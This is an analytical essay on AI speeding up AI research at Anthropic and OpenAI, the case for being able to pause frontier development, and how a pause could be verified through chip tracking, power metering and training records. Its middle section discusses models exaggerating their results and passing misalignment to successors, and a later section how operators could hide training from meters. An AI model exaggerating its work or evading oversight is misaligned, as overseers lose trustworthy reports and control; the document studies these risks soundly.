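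In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of the term, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Those gains may have come after the October report. AI could also contribute a great deal without accelerating progress. As ideas become harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep up its old pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort.

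### Why ten times the speed may only double the pace

Even for Anthropic, a doubling looks small beside 45 times as much code or a rise from 1% to 26% in the share of work that Claude leads. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference, because the tasks that still need people delay the rest. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in the other direction, from the measured pace to how much faster the researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

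The first step is that researchers affect only part of the progress. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find compute multipliers, and the two effects multiply together, so their growth rates add. Let c be the growth rate from compute and s the growth rate from multipliers. If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, multipliers must grow m times as fast, where:

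c + m × s = 2 × (c + s), which gives m = 2 + c/s

If compute and multipliers contributed equally in the past, m is 3, and if compute contributed half as much, m is 2.5. Cotra estimates that m is between 2.5 and 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Second, researchers need chips for their experiments as well as time. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate at which people find multipliers depends on the square root of the product of researchers' effective labour and the compute for experiments. If compute grows as before, raising that rate by a factor of m requires m squared times as much labour, or between four and nine times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may have reached about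 ten times.

That roughly matches the figure of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff have reported informally. The match is weak support, because people have judged their own speed badly before. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, the range before the final adjustment is 4 to 9 times. It would be about 3 to 5 times if labour had twice the weight of experiments, and 8 to 27 times if it had half the weight.

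Similar estimates from Cotra and from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* differ by a factor of eight.

| Estimate | How much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, then about 10 |
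| Anthropic, after its staff survey | About 40 times |

Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which was about fourfold. On that view, its researchers could become several times faster without coming close to a doubling. METR's later finding counts against this view. Unless Anthropic's staff now work some 40 times as fast, which is more than even they estimate, a doubling must take much less uplift than Anthropic thought. Redwood Research also doubted the fourfold figure, because it estimated that this much uplift would already have brought Anthropic close to double speed.

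Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling as a threshold. Under the version in force since July, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

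A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so it cannot show which side of the line Anthropic was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that the company already has. Anthropic's public wording in August was defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic itself was.

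Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the automation index and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details that outsiders would need to check this. Cotra's and Todd's extrapolations both depend on the remaining work being as easy to automate as the work AI already leads. Staff presumably delegated the easiest tasks first, and Epoch AI's test suggests that inventing a better training method is harder to automate.

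## June 2026: three scenarios and the case for being able to pause

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, contains much of the early data on how Anthropic's staff use Claude. In the rest of the essay, Favaro and Clark describe three ways AI development could go, argue that the world should be able to slow or stop it, and give the conditions under which they expect Anthropic to slow down too. They don't ask anyone to stop, although several news outlets reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause.

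### Three futures

In the first scenario, progress stalls, and people keep finding uses for the AI they already have. Growth that looks exponential sometimes turns out to be the steep middle of an S-curve. More compute and data might never give a model the judgement of a great researcher, and progress would then have to wait for an idea as important as the transformer. Developers might also run short of chips or electricity. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far. Even if progress did stall, existing AI would still change a lot. When Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, the model found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks, and fixing them became the bottleneck.

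In the second scenario, AI does most of the research while people decide what to work on and judge the results. This only requires present trends in coding and experiments to continue. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The same gains could help an authoritarian government watch its whole population, or write different propaganda for each person. The pace would depend on the people still involved. By June, Anthropic already had more code than its staff could easily review and far more ideas for projects than it could pursue.

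In the third future, AI systems acquire research judgement as well and build their own successors. In May, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay more cautiously calls this future plausible. It also predicts that most people's lives would change more slowly than the research, because greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election.

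| | Progress stalls | Research is mostly automated | AI builds its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the pace | Missing judgement, or shortages of chips and power | The time people need to choose, review and decide | Compute, and how fast AI finds more efficient methods |
| What people do | Direct the research and adapt to existing AI | Set directions and judge results | Oversee and verify |
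| Likely signs | Test scores flatten although developers keep adding compute | AI leads more work each quarter, and backlogs form wherever people check it | Models choose the research questions, and progress no longer depends on how many researchers a company has |

By December 2026 the evidence fitted the second scenario best. METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, but Claude did none of the company's research with full autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That figure measures effort, so it is weaker evidence than the faster progress at Anthropic.

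A move from the second scenario to the third would be hard to notice, because people might still approve every step. Suppose a company's researchers reject 20% of the experiments AI proposes in January but only 1% in December. The proposals may have improved, or the researchers may no longer understand them well enough to object. The company could find out which by slipping in proposals with known flaws and counting how many the researchers catch.

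### How flaws could pass from one model to the next

Anthropic is least certain about what the third future would mean for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend. Today's models occasionally act against those aims. Anthropic fears that these lapses could become more common and less well understood as models build their successors, and that people could eventually lose control of the models.

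A model that builds its successor would write many of the examples the successor learns from, grade its answers and design the tests it has to pass. Suppose the first model slightly exaggerates its results, as the models in Epoch AI's test did. Some of its examples will contain exaggerated reports, and it will tend to give such reports high marks. The successor then learns to exaggerate a little more and passes the habit on in the same way, without any model having to scheme.

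The danger depends on whether each generation adds more flaws than it removes. Say a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the last. After ten generations the rate is about one in 170. If each generation instead misbehaves 0.8 times as often, because models are good at correcting their predecessors' faults, the rate falls to about one in 93,000. As in Yudkowsky's reactor, whether the factor is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes a very large difference over time.

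People might not be able to tell which of these is happening. If misbehaviour doubles with each generation while the chance of noticing any one case halves, the number of cases people notice stays the same. Anthropic accepts that the tools needed to tell the two trends apart may be impossible to build.

Some experimental evidence supports the pessimistic version. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. The researchers started with aligned models and safe answers, but the models became misaligned over successive rounds. This suggests that removing harmful training data would not be enough to prevent the problem. But the researchers tested only two families of models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they have only a first hypothesis about the cause. A frontier developer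 would also test each generation and add other training data, which might correct the drift.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes six forms that such problems could take. In one, developers update the grader using answers it has already approved, which may strengthen its blind spots in every round. The paper also warns against reading too much into earlier experiments, which show that training a model on something narrow can change its wider behaviour but do not by themselves show drift from one update to the next.

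Slow drift is easy to miss if developers compare each model only with the one before. If a developer rejects any model whose behaviour differs from its predecessor's by more than 5% on some set of tests, ten changes of 3% in the same direction would all pass, even though they add up to 30%. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures every model against the first one, which in this example would flag the second change. The drawback is that deliberate improvements also count as drift, so somebody has to decide which changes are welcome.

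Anthropic also describes a much better possible outcome, in which models are aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. If they can't find any, they might be wise enough to halt development. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) express a related hope in *Built for broad benefit*. They call alignment a hard research problem in its own right and say their researchers will need help from AI systems to make fast progress on it.

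This could well work, but the early generations would have to be trustworthy already, because a model with subtly wrong aims might produce convincing but flawed safety research. Researchers can check some of that work by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the AI finds it, but they can't test this way for kinds of faults that nobody has thought of. A model's refusal to build its successor would help only if the developer respected it, and a company in a hurry might treat the refusal as a defect and train it away.

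### The argument for having the option

The essay's case for being able to pause is informal. With one premise added that it mostly leaves unstated, the argument is:

1. AI progress may become too fast for safety research and public institutions to keep up.
2. A pause that several developers and countries could rely on would take years to prepare.
3. The need for one may become clear only shortly before it is too late.
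4. Having the option would do less harm than lacking it when the world needs it.

So the preparations should begin now, before anyone knows whether a pause will be necessary.

Critics mostly attacked the first premise. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay to some degree a "bait and switch", because it raises the fear of losing control but shows only that people who are still in charge are coding faster. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had not separated the gains due to AI from those due to more compute, data and human research. That breakdown was indeed missing in June, and METR's October assessment partly provided it.

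Marcus was right that no AI system was building its own successor, and he thought the argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration. That argument doesn't require such a system. Even if progress only doubles in speed, safety researchers and legislators have half as long to respond to each advance.

The second premise holds only for a coordinated pause, since a single company can stop at once. Anthropic says that arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty rested on decades of work on inspection and trust. If preparations for an AI pause take four years and a clear warning comes one year before the danger, the work has to begin three years before the warning. By Clark's estimate, perhaps two and a half years were left in June 2026. A sceptic could therefore argue that the preparations would come too late. That is a reason to look for faster, cruder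 arrangements, but it also lowers the value of elaborate ones.

OpenAI gave some support to the third premise in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint from 2 June, which says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. But better measurement, such as METR's work at Anthropic, would give earlier warning and cost much less than building the means to stop. Measurement alone won't settle when to stop, however, as METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the company's early-warning threshold showed.

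The fourth premise is the weakest, because a pause would delay the benefits of better AI. If a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a six-month pause delayed that treatment by six months, 50,000 more people would die. But existing AI would remain available, and the world would spend the pause in something like Anthropic's first future, with many uses of today's models still to discover. The delay to medicine could also be shorter than the pause where clinical trials are the slow step.

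These losses arise only if somebody uses the option, but the power to stop others is dangerous even before anyone uses it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The group notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to preserve its own ability to spy.

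On 12 June, eight days after Anthropic's essay, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers in response, but argued that rival models had the same capability that worried the government. The order restricted access and did not stop anyone from training a model, but it shows that a government can already intervene abruptly, for reasons the company disputes.

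Building the means to pause makes an unnecessary or abusive pause more likely. In this respect it differs from fire insurance, to which it is sometimes compared, because buying insurance doesn't normally make a fire more likely. The argument therefore depends on who could trigger the pause. If several governments had to agree, abuse would be harder, but so would acting in time. If their agreement were required and any pause expired on a set date unless they renewed it, the fourth premise seems reasonable to me only as support for preparing a narrow power over the largest developers. It gives little support to a general power over computing.

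### What Anthropic offered

If the means of checking existed, Anthropic writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. "Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the wording allows Anthropic to slow down without pausing. The essay contains no proposal for what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic did commit to researching the necessary systems, helping to build them, and bringing governments, researchers and other companies together to discuss them.

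As in an assurance game, Anthropic's offer depends on its rivals also pausing, whereas its 2023 promise applied whatever they did. This gives each rival something close to a veto. If six other developers are near the frontier, and each is independently 80% likely to join a pause, the chance that all six join is only about 26%. Anthropic does not say how close to the frontier a developer has to be, so it could later define the group broadly enough to include one that had refused.

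In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, makes the simplest objection to the news coverage, which is that wanting the option to pause is different from asking for a pause. When CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark's answer included "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI is right about the text. It also calls the vagueness a deliberate attempt to please both worried and enthusiastic audiences, which is possible but hard to establish from the essay. ControlAI guessed that Amodei might now speak less against a pause, but Amodei's November essay did the opposite.

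### OpenAI's position

OpenAI published its blueprint two days before Anthropic's essay. It reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense, and argues that democratic governments with better information should decide the pace, rather than any single laboratory. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. It also wants certified outside assessors to periodically examine internal use and progress towards self-improvement.

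Under this plan the centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz calls the plan better than expected but asks what would happen if a test revealed serious danger. He expects that the national security agencies and the president would act anyway, and that the major companies would cooperate. He may be right, but officials would then be deciding whether to stop without agreed rules, and opponents of a pause worry about that kind of power.

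On 8 June Altman and Pachocki went somewhat further and proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already raised the question of slowing the whole field. Neither June document says that OpenAI would slow down if its competitors did, so Anthropic offered more on this point.

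The Decoder found the proposal awkward given OpenAI's first stated goal of building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment research needs such a system. But an automated researcher can also make models more capable, and they do not say how much of its time would go to alignment. If it speeds up both kinds of work equally, safety research will not gain on capabilities research.

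### The stock-market listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, three days before the essay appeared. A week before the filing, it completed a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that some observers suspected the essay was meant to excite investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes an older accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerous. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* argues that the company benefits whether its claim about powerful AI persuades investors to buy or governments to regulate.

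A second version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of seeking regulation for that purpose, which the company denies. Holger Mueller, an analyst whom Fudan University cites, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. Anthropic also released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the essay. This did not break its conditional offer, since nobody else had stopped, but it showed how little the offer required of the company.

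Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relays a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, so they presumably did not think such talk raised the value of their shares. A real pause could also be very expensive for a company valued on the expectation of rapid growth. Anthropic had a plausible commercial motive for discussing a pause and a much weaker one for taking part in one. Its motives matter more for judging whether it would keep its word than for judging its claim that AI was speeding up its research, which METR was later able to examine.

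### Whether a pause could work

The Internet Governance Project thinks a global pause cannot work, whatever Anthropic's motives. In its view, a pause would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to take part. The major powers do not trust one another enough to stop, and would not want rivals inspecting their most advanced technology. Each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, the others would have no way to make it comply.

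Parts of this argument against a pause are overstated. A frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, so a pause could begin with the few developers that have them, although better methods would gradually let more developers do such runs. The claim that everyone would gain by cheating assumes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that feared losing control of its own AI might prefer a joint pause to winning the race. The enforcement objection is much harder to answer, because no authority can compel the United States or China to comply.

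The group also doubts that Anthropic's promised research would address the main obstacle. When the group tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, it found that working out what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, gave a slowdown "zero chance" even without considering China, because, he said, Elon Musk would never agree to one.

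Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supports the attempt despite the poor odds of success. He thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and the difficulty, and he notes that Anthropic's essay never mentions China, whose participation a global pause would require. He expects self-improving AI to shorten development from months to seconds. That goes well beyond the evidence, because training runs and experiments take a long time. He is more convincing when he argues that any enforceable pause would have to involve the few companies that design most AI chips and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates their manufacture.

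Researchers at Fudan University were not persuaded by Anthropic's call for restraint, though it is hard to judge China's likely response from one university's analysis. They cite a report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations, and they argue that this weakens the company's authority to call for restraint. Officials in Beijing who shared that view would not take an American company's word that it had stopped training, and US officials would be no more willing to trust a Chinese company.

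## What a verifiable pause would require

If Washington and Beijing will not take each other's word that their companies have stopped, a pause needs precise terms and a way to check that they are being followed. An agreement has to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which Anthropic left open in its June essay. It also has to settle whom it binds, which activities stop and what happens to a party that cheats.

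People were drafting such agreements by 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide limit on compute for advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower such a limit as algorithms improved. A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary. They want a halt that could last decades, but a six-month pause would need many of the same clauses.

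### The terms of an agreement

The table gives the draft's main terms. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

| Term | MIRI researchers' draft |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every country that joins, led by the United States and China |
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train |
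| What triggers it | Nothing beyond the agreement taking effect |
| What lifts it | Possibly years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse |
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, which acts by consensus and can add members |
| What happens after a breach | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

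A pause would have to cover more countries than the US and China. Scher and colleagues think that a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Their draft agreement therefore denies AI chips to countries that don't join, which also gives those countries a reason to join.

The training limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

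A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a narrower approach in which governments would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. This would cost much less than a general halt, but it would be harder to check because the same chips would stay busy. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

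The two proposals also differ on what should trigger a pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone knows that a dangerous model is close, because nobody can reliably predict when one will appear. IFP's thresholds would let work continue until the evidence justified a change, but they depend on measurements that people can dispute. METR and Anthropic did so with far less at stake than two governments would have.

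Lifting the pause may be harder than starting it. The draft has no end date, and because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to relax them. With a fixed expiry date, either could end the pause by refusing to renew it. That would reduce the risk of the pause lasting longer than needed, but increase the risk of an impatient country ending it too early.

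Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement removes much of the benefit of leaving, but it may also make governments reluctant to join.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a party declares is what the party says it is, and that the party has no large amount of undeclared computing. A perfect meter in every known data centre would solve only the first problem.

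Sales records and export data are a good starting point for locating AI chips, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines for them. But the records don't show where smuggled or resold chips ended up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China. Even at the lower figure, a tenth of those chips could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day.

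Satellites can look for the buildings, power lines and waste heat, but how well this works depends on the size of the site. The table combines the draft's estimates with a figure of 700 watts per H100, which leaves out cooling and other equipment.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
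| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in under two weeks, and nobody can be confident of finding it. Larger models would be harder to train in secret. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy those 1,000 chips for more than three years, so anyone who wanted to finish much sooner would need a site large enough to detect.

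Inspectors have to visit suspected data centres because satellites and electricity data cannot show what a building is for. An aluminium smelter, for example, may use as much power as a large data centre. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year. It also requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides jointly monitor the gates and cameras of declared data centres, so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed. It estimates that this monitoring could be ready in less than two years.

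Governments have long resisted on-site inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to them held up Cold War agreements, and the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. The paper proposes that, to protect trade secrets, inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the chips and the monitoring equipment are in place, and the equipment would determine what the chips are doing.

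### Seeing what the chips are doing

Monitoring built into chips could give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used. Each chip would keep a secure log of its activity for inspectors to analyse later, an idea that goes back at least to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. But the operator has the chip and may have years to tamper with it, and a rival government may not trust the manufacturer either. Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable state.

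*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that existing chips produce, such as power and memory use, to identify training. Its accuracy was 98.2%, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who report these figures in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, prefer a meter outside the operator's control.

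Their method relies on a regular cycle in the power that chips use during training. About once a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Running a finished model for many customers produces no such regular cycle. The timing of the cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers adapted a sonar technique that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

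In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide. The false alarm rate was 1% per five-minute observation. A day contains 288 such observations, so an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine many observations before accusing anyone.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, and its strongest form hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, while wrongly flagging about one in a thousand innocent cases. In small training experiments, hiding the training also required 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

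These are strong results for such a simple instrument, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. Because the meter detects a regular cycle, other work with a similar rhythm can also set it off. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the total amount of hidden computing, though the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

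Inspectors could also check training records by rerunning work. A developer would hand over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training on computers they trust and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 100 of a run's 10,000 intervals, repeating 300 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval, using 3% of the original compute. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code and data specifically to pass such partial checks, a problem they list as unsolved. Inspectors also could not use these records to detect a run that the developer never declared.

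People can notice things that instruments miss, including the purpose of an experiment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They propose interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how much embedded staff can learn and how much a company may want to redact. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A small group in a military laboratory would be much harder to learn about than a commercial company.

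| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and export data | Who bought chips, and how many | Smuggling, resale and what the chips do |
| Satellites and grid data | Large sites | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones |
| On-site inspection | The number and condition of chips | Undeclared sites and past activity |
| Monitoring built into chips | Detailed activity | Tampering, and chips without the feature |
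| Outside power meters | Large, regular training runs | Research that resembles ordinary use |
| Training records | Whether a declared run matches its description | Undeclared runs |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Intentions and concealment | Small, loyal groups |

Combining verification methods helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But if one government controls the data centre, the chip supplier and the employees, it may be able to defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of compliance, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

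IFP reports that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. It proposes a contest in which teams would receive small clusters, agree to mock treaties and win prizes for violating the treaties without being caught. It also wants a pilot data centre that combines every kind of checking. IFP expects that, until technical verification methods exist, any international agreement would probably rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

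### Why automated research is harder to check

Most of the technical methods for verifying a pause are designed to detect large training runs. Automated research can make a lot of progress without one, and the power use of model copies doing research would look much like that of copies serving customers.

The research copies would also need little of a developer's computing capacity. If OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, one thousandth of the chips would run 20,000, or 2,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. No inspector could distinguish a diversion that small from normal changes in customer demand.

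The AI researchers would still need experiments, which leave more of a trace. But many experiments are small training runs, similar to the jobs customers pay for when they fine-tune models on their own data. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, small training and fine-tuning jobs used a tenth of the AI workload's peak power even in the innocent case. The test was designed to detect one dominant training run, so experiments that stayed within that share would not stand out.

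Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In their 2025 draft, they added that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, an agreement would have to control how companies use their models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive.

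One way to verify a pause is to inspect the work itself. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its own memory. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would be hard if they are pausing partly because they don't trust advanced AI. A company could also hide a forbidden project by dividing it into innocent-looking pieces, such as a thousand separate requests to speed up a piece of code.

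As a cruder fallback, the draft requires a data centre's AI chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot tell whether it is complying. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. A shutdown would hurt everyone who uses the existing models, including hospitals and safety researchers, so governments would presumably use it only in an emergency or for a short time.

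### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, then t months after the limit takes effect, the same limit permits 2^(t/8) times as much effective training as it did at the start. The table applies this to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Months | Compute needed for the same capability | Effective training under the fixed limit | Limit that would hold capability steady |
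|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 times | 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 | 50% | 2 times | 5 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 25% | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 24 | 12.5% | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could legally train a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. The eight-month figure is an assumption, but it is close to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a threefold fall each year, which would give a factor of nine over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold.

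Better algorithms would also make cheating harder to detect. To keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more capable, the draft would have to lower their maximum size from 16 H100s to two, and small clusters are already the hardest to find. The most effective way of hiding from the power meter raised the compute required by a factor of 1.9 to 3.7, but at this rate algorithmic progress would offset that in about 8 to 15 months.

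Automated research could weaken the compute limit faster. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every four months instead of every eight, it would fall 64-fold over two years instead of eightfold. A model that initially needed a thousand times the limit could be trained within it after about 40 months instead of 80.

To address this, the draft lets the director of its technical body lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to agree. It also bans research that would make training more efficient. A pause would itself slow such research by stopping the largest experiments, so eight months may be too pessimistic. But the ban is the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might find a useful algorithm.

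### The comparison with missiles

Anthropic's example of verification between rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. Verifying it meant counting missiles and launchers, and the permitted number was zero.

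Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Inspections could continue for 13 years. Inspectors continuously monitored the perimeter and gates of former missile factories. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but this monitoring did not let them inside the factory.

The closest parallel for AI is a chip factory. There are few such factories, and inspectors could record each batch of chips as it leaves and follow it to a declared data centre. However, chips are much smaller than missiles, and their capabilities are harder to judge from outside.

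The comparison with missile inspections is much weaker at the data centre. A single banned missile proved a violation, but a pause would leave AI chips legal and forbid only some of their uses. Inspectors at the gate would learn almost nothing about how the chips were being used. Destroying a missile is also permanent, whereas a developer can keep a copy of a supposedly deleted model's weights on a few storage drives. And unlike the materials needed to build a missile, the computing power needed to train an equally capable model can fall to an eighth within two years.

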